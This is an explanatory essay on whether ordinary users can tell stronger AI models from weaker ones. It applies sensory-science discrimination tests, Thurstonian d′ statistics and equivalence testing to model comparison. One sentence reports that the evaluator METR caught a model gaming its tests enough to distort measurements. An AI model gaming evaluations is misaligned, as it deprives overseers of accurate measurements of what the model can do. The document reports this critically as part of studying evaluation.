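# Can ordinary users tell stronger AI models from weaker ones?

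## What it means to tell a stronger model from a weaker one

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write answers to what people type. Companies offer these models mostly through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and every few months they release versions that score higher on tests. People often judge the models, by choosing one chatbot over another, pressing a thumbs-up button, or voting between two answers on a public comparison site. Developers use those judgments to rank models and train new ones. It is an empirical question whether the people judging can perceive that one model is better than another. Food companies have long studied a similar question by running blind tests to learn whether tasters can tell two recipes apart.

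In a July 2026 post, Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the AI cloud company Hyperbolic, wrote that he could tell colas apart in a blind test. For 95% of his daily uses, though, he said he probably couldn't do the same with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z AI. Joanne Jang, who previously led work on model behavior at OpenAI, replied that the difference becomes clear when you ask the models to build a website.

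*Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), a bulletin from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, lists Fable 5 at 60 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, Sol at 59 and GLM-5.2 at 51. It would not be surprising if Jin could not tell Fable 5 from Sol, since they are only one point apart. Failing to tell Fable 5 from GLM-5.2 would be more interesting, because until that June only Anthropic and OpenAI had any model that scored 51 or above.

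Jin and Jang can both be right. The 95% is an offhand, unmeasured guess, but suppose it holds and each request has an independent one-in-twenty chance of exposing the gap. The chance of meeting at least one such request in *n* tries is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 requests and 90% at 45. A heavy user would send that many within days. But this works only for someone who sends every request to both models. A person with one chatbot who gets a mediocre website has no second website to compare it with.

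### Noticing, preferring and ranking

People who argue about whether users can tell models apart usually conflate three questions: whether the user notices any difference, which answer the user prefers, and whether the user can say which model is stronger.

Sensory scientists distinguish discrimination tests from preference tests. In a discrimination test, such as picking the odd cup out of a blind cola tasting, people only have to notice a difference. In a preference test, they say which of two products they like better. Asking chatbot users which model is stronger differs from both, and is roughly like asking tasters which cola cost more to make or came from the better factory.

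Suppose Ana asks two unnamed models for a letter demanding her deposit back from a landlord. One letter is curt and gives the correct legal deadline. The other is warm, fills a page, and gets the deadline wrong by two weeks. Ana notices that the letters differ, but she prefers the worse one, the warm letter, and sends it. Asked which letter came from the stronger model, she picks the curt one because a friend told her that clever models do not waste words. She is right, but only by luck, because she never checked the deadline. A single correct guess is therefore poor evidence that a user can tell a stronger model from a weaker one.

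Preferring one model and judging which is stronger both depend on being able to notice a difference between them. A person who can't notice any difference will still state a preference when a researcher asks for one, but that preference will be random, and so will any opinion about which model is stronger.

A real difference can also exist without any user noticing it. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a program that identifies a language model from its one-word answers. In one trial, ten models hidden behind random code names each answered 93 to 96 questions, and the program recorded its guesses before anyone read the key. It identified all ten correctly, though with so few models the 95% interval extends down to 69%. In another trial, 14 models answered 31 questions four times each while under instructions such as playing "Ava, a friendly assistant". The program still picked the right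 model from 94 candidates between 91% and 94% of the time. Very small samples of text therefore contain enough differences to identify a model, but these differences don't show how good the model is.

In professional work too, the more appealing output can come from the weaker model. In Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase benchmark, models carry out long office projects and hand in files. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), Sol's slides and spreadsheets were the most visually attractive of any model's, but Sol met 42% of the items on the checklist of task requirements, while Fable 5 met 56%. A manager who leafed through both sets of slides might well choose Sol's. The judges of attractiveness were themselves language models, so this is not yet evidence about managers, but it does show that the better-looking work met fewer of the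 requirements.

Preference also varies with who is asking. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) described four imaginary programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer. They had a model rewrite standard coding problems as each programmer might phrase them, and a language model judge the answers from that person's point of view. With the original problems, the judge playing the beginner preferred GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons. With the rewritten problems, the figure was 77%. With rewrites that were not personalized, it was only 6%, so the change came from fitting the problem to the person, not from rewording alone. No human voted in this experiment, and the problems were short coding exercises. Still, a swing that large makes it hard to treat "people prefer model A" as a fact about model A alone.

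### Stronger, and safer

Here, one model is stronger than another if it succeeds more often at tasks whose results somebody can check, such as writing code that runs, doing a calculation, or answering a factual question with a known answer. This difference in capability must be defined independently of users' opinions, because otherwise it would be circular to ask whether users can perceive it.

A single test is too narrow to measure a model's general capability, so researchers combine many tests into a capability index. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes one that it compares to an IQ test. For each benchmark, its staff fit a curve that relates a model's general score to its expected result, and they infer how hard the benchmark is from models tested on several benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only when compared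 between models. Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model can be very capable in its own field and still get a low score. It also acknowledges that developers can tune a model to popular benchmarks, and that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) may do this more aggressively.

Epoch AI points out that a benchmark is not much use for telling which models are more capable when nearly all of them score close to 0% or close to 100%. This bears on Jin's remark, because everyday requests can work the same way. If three models all convert a recipe correctly and all draft a passable email, even an attentive reader can't tell from the results which model is stronger. Building a website is more like a hard benchmark, because models can still fail at different parts of it. So some users who seem unable to tell models apart may just be making requests that are too easy, and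 an experiment has to be able to separate these two explanations.

Artificial Analysis builds its index differently, and the current version averages nine evaluations in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The July scores for Jin's three models come from an earlier version. Most of the tasks have checkable results, though part of the AA-Briefcase score, which makes up 15% of the total, depends on language models' judgments of analysis and presentation. The tests are mainly in English. The July scores for Sol and GLM-5.2 were also measured at maximum reasoning effort, and a chatbot user may well get a lower setting. So a nine-point gap on the index is only an approximate guide to how much the models will differ for a given user.

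A difference in safety is separate from a difference in strength. One model is safer than another if it less often states falsehoods, flatters or manipulates the user, or takes unauthorised actions. This definition leaves out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, which matters a great deal, because ordinary users rarely have occasion to find out.

The two kinds of difference overlap in practice. The Artificial Analysis index includes a model's hallucination rate, or how often it gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted ignorance, and one of the index's office-automation tests gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule it was supposed to follow. But a model can become stronger and less safe at the same time. Artificial Analysis reported that Sol answered slightly more factual questions correctly than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but also hallucinated at a higher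 rate. The software engineer Addy Osmani noted that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models before release, had caught Sol gaming METR's tests often enough to distort the measurements. A user asking Sol for a dinner recipe would have no way to notice this.

### The ordinary user

An ordinary user is someone who uses a chatbot for their own purposes, has no practice in evaluating models, and is not a specialist in the subject of the question. A nurse, for example, is an ordinary user when she asks about her lease but not when she asks about a drug dose.

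ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom a little over 100 million pay, according to a Bloomberg report that the Chinese outlet DoNews summarised in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* in December 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, so capability indices built on English tests may not reflect how well models work for them.

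Ordinary users mostly ask for help with everyday tasks. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted conversations by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80%. In the same study, programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, a figure UNU highlights in *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Jang's website belongs in that small share, if it belongs anywhere in the data. I would not match the 4.2% with Jin's remaining 5%, because hard requests also turn up in law, medicine and arithmetic, and OpenAI's regular usage data for individual accounts, *Signals individual data* (2026), leaves out company accounts and the coding product Codex. The mix also changes as people gain experience. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct kinds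 of task they had tried.

The people who argue in public about which model is best, including Jin and Jang, are a different population from ordinary users. Itzhak and colleagues also surveyed 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing", which means trying a model on one's own prompts and judging by feel. Of these, 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. This is limited evidence that ordinary users perceive things benchmarks miss, because 47% of the volunteers were AI experts and another 47% were technical practitioners, leaving about three who were neither. The volunteers were also recalling models whose names they knew, and they may well have known the scores beforehand.

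### Blind judgment, and an hour of work

A judgment is blind if the user does not know which model wrote the answer, and labelled if the user does. A label brings expectations, so a rating of a named model partly reflects the model's reputation. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) varied the description of a model's capabilities while keeping the quality of its output fixed. Changes in people's impressions of the model were associated with whether it had met their expectations (coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two questionnaires), but had no detectable relation to its performance (−0.01 and 0.11).

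Hiding the models' names does not by itself turn a preference test into a discrimination test. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site that an anonymous developer put up after many users objected to GPT-5 in 2025 and asked for the older GPT-4o back. The site showed visitors pairs of unlabelled answers, took their votes, and then revealed which model they had favoured. The result could surprise a visitor who had claimed to prefer GPT-4o, but it could not establish whether that visitor perceived any difference, because the site would also have named a favourite for someone voting at random. The site also used the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning, so even a well-designed test there would have covered only one setting of the model.

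How long the user spends with a model matters as much as whether there is a label. Someone who spends half a minute reading one answer judges mostly what is on the surface. The engineer Sean Goedecke argues that this is why long, chatty, emoji-filled answers can do well in arena votes, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, even though people who use the models behind them for work don't much like those models. This is opinion rather than research, but the mechanism is plausible. In an hour of work, a user finds out whether the model remembers an instruction from twenty minutes ago and whether what it built runs. Much of the capability of modern models lies in longer jobs like this. On AA-Briefcase, for example, Artificial Analysis lets a model take up to 500 steps on a single task. Jang's example also works for people who can't code, because they can still click on the buttons.

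Telling a stronger model from a weaker one is a different task from telling a machine from a human. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona. This result doesn't show whether they could have told GPT-4.5 from a stronger model.

### What depends on the answer

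If users mostly cannot tell which model is stronger, a leaderboard built on their votes either ranks models by something else or needs an enormous number of votes to detect the little that users do perceive. The problem is more serious in training, because developers adjust models toward the answers people preferred, which reinforces whatever wins votes, whether or not it is correct. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, found that substance outweighed surface qualities by about 2.5 to 1 in its own preference data, but that pooling everyone's preferences inflated the reward for flattery to more than double its true size. Buyers also have money at stake. In July 2026, Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, Sol cost $1.04 and GLM-5.2 cost $0.32. Someone in Jin's position who pays for Fable 5 is spending more than eight times as much as they need to on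 most requests, but may still be right to do so if the remaining few are the ones that matter.

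## How sensory science measures whether people notice a difference

Suppose Jin says he can tell two colas apart in a blind test. To check, someone pours him three cups, two of one cola and one of the other, and he picks the odd one out. If he tastes no difference, he still has a one-in-three chance of being right, so one correct pick is weak evidence. Eight correct picks in twelve attempts would be stronger evidence, because someone guessing does that well less than 2% of the time.

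Sensory scientists call this the triangle test. It is one of several discrimination tests, and a company's choice of test matters a great deal. The same people tasting the same two drinks can seem almost unable to tell them apart in one test and fairly good at it in another.

### What the tasters do

In a triangle test, the tester gives each person three samples, says that two are the same, and asks which one is different. The international standard for the test, ISO's *Analyse sensorielle — Méthodologie — Essai triangulaire* (2021), lists six serving orders for products A and B (ABB, AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA and BAB). Testers use them equally often, so that a habit of picking the middle sample neither helps nor hurts. Each sample carries a code, preferably a random three-digit number. Testers hide irrelevant clues, for instance by dimming the lights if the two products differ slightly in colour.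 Tasters may not answer "no difference". If they notice none, they have to pick at random, and can write in the comments that they guessed.

ISO also tells testers not to ask people which sample they prefer after they have picked the odd one, because that choice may bias their answer. A company that wants to know both whether people notice a difference and which sample they prefer has to run separate tests.

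In the duo-trio test, the taster first gets a sample labelled as the reference, then two coded samples, one of which is the same product as the reference. The taster says which one matches. A taster who guesses will be right half the time on average.

The tetrad test uses four samples, two of each product, and the taster sorts them into two pairs. There are three ways to do this, so guessing succeeds one time in three. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Tetrad Test* (2024) requires testers to ask for two groups of two and forbids asking for the two most similar samples. Suppose a taster perceives the sweetness of four lemonades as 1 and 4 (both recipe A) and 5 and 8 (both recipe B). Sorting them into a less sweet pair and a sweeter pair gives the right answer, but the two most similar samples are the 4 and the 5, which come from different recipes.

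In the tests described so far, the taster has to find the difference without knowing what it is, but in a forced-choice test the tester names it. In the simplest version, two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC), the taster gets one sample of each product and must say which is sweeter, saltier, or has more of whatever quality the tester has named. A guess is right half the time. In 3-AFC, the taster gets the same three cups as in a triangle test but must say which is sweetest, and a guess is right one time in three.

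The statistics are the same for every test described so far. If *n* people answer and each has a probability *p₀* of guessing correctly, the probability that guesswork alone yields at least *x* right answers is

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, i) · p₀ⁱ · (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = x to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. If this comes out below 5%, the usual conclusion is that at least some tasters perceived something. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives the example of a duo-trio test with 20 answers. Fifteen right answers are significant (2.1%), while fourteen are not (5.8%).

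The same–different test needs other statistics. A taster gets two samples, which on some trials are identical, and says whether they are the same or different. Guessing has no fixed success rate here, because some people say "different" at the slightest suspicion and others only when they are sure. The tester therefore compares how often people say "same" about identical pairs, which serve as controls, with how often they say it about different ones.

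### From right answers to d′

A percentage of right answers is hard to interpret on its own, since 60% would be unimpressive in a 2-AFC test but excellent in a triangle test. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone supplied a common scale in 1927. In his model, the same product can produce a different perceived value with each sip, depending on the taster's attention, saliva, what they tasted last, and other factors.

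Suppose cola B has more sugar than cola A, and the perceived sweetness of A follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The perceived sweetness of B follows the same curve, shifted up by a distance d′. This distance is the gap between the colas' average perceived sweetness, measured in standard deviations of the taster's noise. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and nobody can tell the colas apart. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Estimating Thurstonian Discriminal Distances* (2003) uses δ for the true distance and d′ for its estimate, but Christensen uses the terms interchangeably, and the distinction doesn't matter here.

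The formula for 2-AFC follows in two steps. The taster answers correctly whenever this particular sip of B seems sweeter than this particular sip of A, in other words when B − A is above zero. The difference between two independent normal values is itself normal, with an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, since the variances add. Therefore

P = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If 76% of answers are right, running the formula backwards gives a d′ of 1.

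For 3-AFC, with two cups of A and one of B, the taster is right when B seems sweeter than both cups of A. If B's perceived sweetness happens to be z, each cup of A falls below it with probability Φ(z), and both do with probability Φ(z)². Averaging over all the values that B might take gives

P = ∫ φ(z − d′) · Φ(z)² dz,

where φ is the height of the bell curve.

In a duo-trio test, the taster doesn't know to look for sweetness and can only compare distances. Call the reference R, the matching sample X and the other sample Y. The taster is right when X seems closer to R than Y does, and a little algebra shows that this happens exactly when Y − X and Y + X − 2R have the same sign. Both quantities have an average of d′. Their standard deviations are √2 and √6, and they are independent. The chance that both are positive or both negative is therefore

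P = 1 − Φ(d′/√2) − Φ(d′/√6) + 2 · Φ(d′/√2) · Φ(d′/√6).

The triangle works in a similar way. Suppose two of the cups are A. The taster picks out B when the two As seem closer to each other than either is to B. For that, B has to lie at least one and a half times as far from the midpoint of the As as the As lie from each other. If the two As happen to strike the taster as far apart, B has to be very different indeed. Adding up the chances over every possible gap between the As gives

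P = 2 ∫ [Φ(a − √3 · z) + Φ(−a − √3 · z)] · φ(z) dz, for z from 0 to infinity, where a = d′ · √(2/3).

The first term covers cases where B seems sweeter than both As. The second covers cases where B, by chance, seems less sweet than both, and the taster gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

These formulas let a tester compare results from different tests. A panel that scored 42% in a triangle test and one that scored 76% in a 2-AFC test found differences of about the same size. But ASTM's procedures assume that the products differ along a single dimension and that both are equally noisy. Two colas that differ in sweetness, fizz and smell don't fit the first assumption well.

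The model also explains why standards forbid "no difference" as an answer in the tests with a fixed guessing rate. In a same–different test, a taster says "different" when the gap between two perceived values exceeds a personal threshold. At d′ = 1, a cautious taster who calls 20% of identical pairs different will call 31% of truly different pairs different. A less cautious taster with the same sensitivity might call 50% of identical pairs different and 60% of truly different pairs. The second taster identifies nearly twice as many real differences only because of a lower threshold.

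A 2-AFC test can include a "no difference" option as long as the analysis estimates the threshold as well as d′. Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012) worked out how to do this in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*. They point out that the test is technically identical to a preference test with a "no preference" option, so the same mathematics applies when people vote for a favourite and may declare a tie.

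### The paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators

The table shows how often tasters answer correctly at two values of d′, and how many answers a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The tetrad's success rates and sample sizes come from ASTM's tetrad standard. The other sample sizes come from exact binomial calculations.

| Test | Right by guessing | Right at d′ = 0.5 | Right at d′ = 1 | Answers needed at d′ = 0.5 | Answers needed at d′ = 1 |
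|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | 50% | 63.8% | 76.0% | 82 | 23 |
| 3-AFC | 33.3% | 48.3% | 63.4% | 71 | 16 |
| Tetrad | 33.3% | 37.8% | 49.4% | 727 | 61 |
| Triangle | 33.3% | 35.6% | 41.8% | 2,756 | 202 |
| Duo-trio | 50% | 52.2% | 58.2% | about 3,100 | 228 |

The 3-AFC and triangle tests can use the same tasters and the same cups, and the guessing rate is one in three in both. Yet at d′ = 1, tasters get 63% right when asked for the sweetest cup (3-AFC) and 42% when asked for the odd one out (triangle). Tasters who fail the triangle test can go on to identify the sweeter drink. In 1970 the statistician Norman Gridgeman called this the paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators.

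Jan Frijters resolved it at the end of that decade. According to his *Obituary*, he showed that the gap comes from the difference between the two tasks. For example, a taster might perceive the sweetness of two cups of the weaker cola as 3 and 5, and that of one cup of the stronger cola as 6. Asked for the sweetest, the taster correctly picks the 6. Asked for the odd one out, the taster wrongly picks the 3, because the 5 and the 6 are close together, even though the cups taste the same to them as before. Michael O'Mahony, at the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues later ran such comparisons with real tasters and found the predicted gap.

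Christensen describes the two ways of deciding as "skimming", where the taster takes the highest value on a known scale, and comparing distances, which is less efficient. Skimming requires somebody to know what the difference is and the tasters to know how to recognise it. A tester who asks which of two colas is sweeter, when they differ in bitterness, may well get answers no better than guesses. ASTM warns that training tasters with examples of a particular taint makes them better at spotting it but may make them worse at noticing anything else. So a triangle or tetrad test is still the right choice when nobody can say in advance how two products differ, provided the tester has the resources for it.

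### How many answers a test needs

At d′ = 0.5, which many food companies would call a small difference, a 2-AFC test needs 82 answers and a triangle test needs 2,756, or 34 times as many. Daniel Ennis drew attention to such gaps in *The Power of Sensory Discrimination Methods* in 1993, and ASTM adapted its tables of success rates from that paper.

This happens because the success rates approach guessing at different speeds as the difference gets small. In 2-AFC, the excess over guessing shrinks in proportion to d′. In a duo-trio test, the excess is 2 × (Φ(d′/√2) − ½) × (Φ(d′/√6) − ½), a product of two small numbers, so it shrinks with the square of d′. The same is true of the triangle test. The number of answers needed generally rises with the inverse square of the excess, so halving a small d′ requires about four times as many answers in a 2-AFC test but around sixteen times as many in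 a triangle or duo-trio test. The table comes close to this, with factors of 3.6 for 2-AFC and 13.6 for the triangle.

The triangle test also measures d′ less precisely than the 3-AFC test. Based on ASTM's tables, if 100 answers in a triangle test gave an estimated d′ of 1, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.38 to 1.62, compared with 0.67 to 1.33 for 100 answers in a 3-AFC test. The triangle test's interval is so wide that the difference could be trivial or quite obvious.

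Like the triangle test, the tetrad does not require the tester to name the difference, but at d′ = 0.5 it needs about a quarter as many answers. However, its fourth sample gives people more to remember and more chance to tire. *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children* (Garcia and Ennis, 2012) measured this effect by giving children both tests with the same products. The fourth sample lowered the effective d′, but the tetrad remained the more powerful test. This result is reassuring for food, but it may not hold for samples that take minutes to evaluate, and ASTM suggests tests with fewer samples when the products cause a lot of fatigue.

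Adding a few more tasters can make a test less likely to detect a difference, because the number of correct answers needed for a significant result can only go up in whole numbers. In one of Christensen's examples, a triangle test with 297 answers has an 80.2% chance of detecting a d′ of 0.9. Rounding up to 300 answers lowers that chance to 77.4%.

### Counting "discriminators"

Long before d′ became common in food research, testers had another way of interpreting their results, and many still use it. They assume that some people always perceive the difference and that the rest always guess. If *Pc* is the proportion of right answers and *P₀* the guessing rate, the proportion of discriminators is

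(Pc − P₀) / (1 − P₀).

If 50% of tasters get a triangle test right, for example, an estimated 25% perceived the difference, since a third of the other 75% would guess correctly.

ASTM's triangle standard (2018) defines this number as the proportion of the population that can distinguish between the two products. That makes it useful for presenting results to managers, because "a quarter of our customers will notice" is easy to understand, while few managers know what to do with a d′ of 1.3.

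The estimated share of discriminators depends on the test. At d′ = 1, the formula gives 52% in a 2-AFC test, 45% in 3-AFC, 24% in a tetrad, 16% in a duo-trio test and 13% in a triangle. A company could therefore report that half its customers will notice a new recipe, or that one in eight will, depending on which test it used. Gridgeman's paradox is a paradox only if we assume that people either perceive the difference or don't. Under that assumption, the same tasters should score equally well in 3-AFC and the triangle, because the guessing rates are equal.

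Christensen, citing Ennis, calls it "almost always an unreasonable assumption" that people either always discriminate or always guess. One exception is that some people inherit an inability to taste certain bitter compounds, so a test with one of these would divide a panel fairly cleanly. For most differences, it is more plausible that everyone sometimes notices the difference but no one does so reliably. In that case, "13% can tell" is wrong about practically every individual.

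The standards have been moving towards Thurstone's model without dropping the older one. The foreword to the English edition of ISO's *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Triangle test* (2021) lists guidance on the Thurstonian model as an addition to the "previously emphasized guessing model". Reporting the proportion of discriminators is fine as long as the report also says which test produced it and nobody compares it with a figure from a different test.

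### Testing the same person more than once

One answer per person cannot show whether a few people perceive the difference well or everybody perceives it slightly. If twenty people each do a single 2-AFC trial and twelve are right, all of them may have had a 60% chance of being right, or five may have had a 90% chance while the other fifteen were guessing, which also averages 60%. Thirty trials per person would help distinguish these cases. In the first, nearly everyone would get around 18 right. In the second, five people would get around 27 and the rest around 15.

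Repetition is therefore informative, but it complicates the statistics. Ten people who do three triangles each give thirty answers, and those answers are not independent if some of the people are better tasters than others. The usual remedy is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that each person has their own probability of being right, and that these probabilities vary between people according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If μ is the average probability, the number of right answers that a person gives in *k* trials has a variance of

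k · μ(1 − μ) · [1 + (k − 1)γ],

where γ is 0 if everyone is equally good and approaches 1 as people divide into those who are always right and those who are always wrong. With three trials each and γ = 0.2, the variance is 1.4 times what the simple binomial predicts, so the thirty answers carry about as much information as 21 from separate people.

The plain version of the model lets a person's long-run success rate fall below the guessing rate, which makes little sense in a forced-choice test. The chance-corrected version prevents this by applying the beta distribution to each person's probability of discriminating, then adding correct guesses. A newer approach builds differences between people into Thurstone's model. *Thurstonian models for sensory discrimination tests as generalized linear models* shows how to estimate d′ directly with an ordinary regression. *Individual differences in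 replicated multi-product experiments with Thurstonian mixed models* adds a random effect for each taster, so one analysis can cover several products and people of varying skill.

A tester who only wants to know whether there is any perceptible difference can ignore all this. If nobody perceives a difference, everyone is guessing and has the same chance of being right, so the simple binomial test remains valid for the thirty answers from ten people, as ISO notes. The binomial test is not valid for using those answers to show that two products are similar, because a similarity test starts from the assumption that some difference exists, and people may vary in how well they perceive it.

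The results also depend on who is tested. ISO expects a panel of the manufacturer's own employees to give more precise results than the same number of inexperienced consumers. ASTM advises choosing tasters of unknown sensitivity when the results are meant to represent the general public, and tasters with proven ability when the aim is to protect the product. If a panel of experts notices a change, that doesn't show that ordinary consumers would notice it.

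### When nobody finds a difference

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that two products are alike. ISO gives 24 to 30 as the usual number of tasters for a triangle test. If a company changed its recipe enough that people could pick out the sweeter version 76% of the time in a direct comparison (a d′ of 1), a triangle test with 30 tasters would have less than a one-in-four chance of reaching significance. The company would most likely conclude that nobody could tell the difference.

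To show that two products are similar, the tester first decides how large a difference would matter. The test assumes the difference is at least that large, and the tester looks for evidence against this assumption, namely fewer right answers than such a difference would produce. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. ISO says it takes about 60 tasters, compared with 30 for a difference test, and stresses that "similar" does not mean "identical". Testers cannot prove that two products are identical, only that any difference is too small to matter in practice.

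With a small sample, even a score at or below the guessing rate may not be enough to show that two products are the same. In one of Christensen's examples, 15 people take a 3-AFC test and only four are right, when guessing alone should produce five. If a fifth of people could discriminate, a score this low would still occur 9.6% of the time, so the test cannot rule out that possibility at the 5% level. The upper end of the 95% interval for d′ is 0.72.

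Larger tests have a problem too, because they work well only if the products are almost indistinguishable. Christensen considers a duo-trio test with 100 answers, meant to show that fewer than a third of people can tell the products apart. If nobody can, the test succeeds 96% of the time. If a fifth of people can, it succeeds only 38% of the time, so it usually fails to show that the products are similar even though they are well within the tester's own limit.

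How strict an equivalence test is depends mostly on its limit, which no statistical method can supply. According to ASTM's tables, a tetrad test needs 61 people to show that d′ is below 1 and 728 to show that it is below 0.5, with a 5% risk of wrongly declaring similarity and an 80% chance of correctly declaring it if there is no difference. ASTM acknowledges that there is no consensus about which values are small. It roughly suggests that a cautious company might treat anything up to 0.5 as small, and a company more willing to take risks might go up to 1.

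If the limit for an equivalence test is set too high, the test can classify two products as similar even when people easily tell them apart. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (Bi and Kuesten, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that most people can easily distinguish two products when d′ is above 2. Its example of an equivalence test sets the limit at 3, and a sample with a d′ of 2.49 passes as similar to the control (p = 0.025). The calculation is correct, but people would tell that sample from the control 96% of the time in a 2-AFC test.

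## Designing a discrimination test for language models

Showing people an unlabelled answer from Fable 5 and another from GLM-5.2 and asking which they like better is a preference test. ASTM notes in its standard for such tests that the method does not address whether people perceive the two samples as different.

### Why a vote cannot settle the question

Suppose 100 people vote and split 50:50. They may have noticed no difference and chosen at random, or they may all have noticed one, with half preferring short answers and half preferring long ones. The market-research magazine Quirk's describes how to distinguish these explanations by giving each person the same blind pair a second time. Nearly all of the 100 will repeat their first choice if tastes are divided, whereas about 50 will switch if everyone is guessing.

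Random choices rarely produce a 70:30 split in a large sample, so a lopsided vote shows that at least some people noticed a difference. An even vote is only weak evidence that nobody did. Money (2014) describes a 1964 study in which a few hundred volunteers tasted five lagers that experts considered noticeably different. The drinkers rated their usual brands higher when the bottles were labeled, but showed virtually no preferences when they weren't. We can't tell from the ratings whether they missed the differences or tasted them and didn't care.

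When a test offers a "no preference" option, people choose it less often than they should. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of identical products, mostly potato chips, and asked which they preferred. Only about 30% chose "no preference". Moving the option to a different place on the answer sheet had no significant effect, but offering two or three versions of it raised the share of people choosing one of them to as much as 60%. Korean consumers used the single option less than Americans did.

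Sensory scientists now use identical pairs as a kind of placebo. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) included them in tests of chips, orange juice and cookies in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*. They wanted to measure the hidden demands of the test, such as the pressure to name a favourite when asked. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues worked out how to test the answers about a real pair against those about a placebo pair. They cite a proposal to establish an "identicality norm" for each type of product, meaning the share of people who state a preference between identical samples.

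If, for example, 70% of people stated a preference between chatbot answers even when the models were identical, then finding that 70% stated a preference between two different models would not be evidence that anyone had noticed a difference. The evidence would have to come from how those preferences were divided. Identical models would produce a 35:35 split, whereas a 45:25 split could indicate that people had noticed a difference.

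The placebo pair can also identify people who avoid the "no preference" option. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, discuss removing these people from the analysis. That seems unwise when testing language models, because at the rate Jeon and colleagues found, it would remove most of the panel, and the cautious people who remained might not be typical users.

### What existing tests can and cannot show

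A discrimination test avoids these problems, but it can still mislead if it is too small. In 2009, Robin Goldstein, Seamus Campbell and Alexis Herschkowitsch ran a triangle test of Czechvar, Heineken and Stella Artois in Portland, Oregon. The tasting became the basis of a paper by Goldstein and the economists Johan Almenberg and Anna Dreber (Blind Taste, *hide the label hide the difference*, 2014). The 138 tasters were split across three rounds, each comparing a different pair of the beers (Econlife, 2015). They did slightly better than chance in the first round and worse than chance in the other two. Gevirtz, in *For Euro pale lagers difference is in label, not taste*, quotes Goldstein's conclusion that "the products are interchangeable".

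That conclusion is too strong. If the lagers had been a d′ of 1 apart, a triangle test with 138 answers would have missed the difference about a third of the time. Each pair of brands had about 46 tasters, if the rounds were of equal size, which gave only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference that large. At a d′ of 0.5, all 138 answers together would have had a 13% chance of detecting the difference. The result is good evidence that the lagers were not obviously different, but it doesn't show that they taste the same.

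There appears to be no published triangle or duo-trio test of two language models. The closest study, *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), compares models with people. In a forced-choice test, 3,824 people saw pairs of written answers to questions about short stories that involve deception, irony or misunderstanding. One answer in each pair was by a human and the other by GPT-4 or GPT-5. When participants had to pick the AI's answer, d′ was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. When they had to pick the human's answer, d′ was 1.10 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-5.

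With GPT-5, people did much better when asked to pick out the AI's answer than when asked to pick out the human's, even though identifying one also identifies the other. Asking "which model is stronger?" may therefore give a different d′ from asking "which is weaker?", so a tester should try both wordings in a pilot.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a simple statistical program could tell human answers from GPT-5's. Using features such as length, typos and punctuation, it did so with 92.5% accuracy, so people struggled with GPT-5 mostly because they failed to use the available clues. A test of two language models needs a similar check, because low scores could mean either that readers missed the differences or that the answers had no detectable differences.

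### Two answers from the same model

Two cups of cola from the same bottle are practically identical, but a language model usually writes a different answer each time someone asks it the same question. In a triangle test of language models, the two matching samples out of three must be separate answers from the same model. If one were a copy of the other, anyone could find the odd one out by matching the first few words. The test then measures whether two models' answers differ from each other more than each model's own answers vary.

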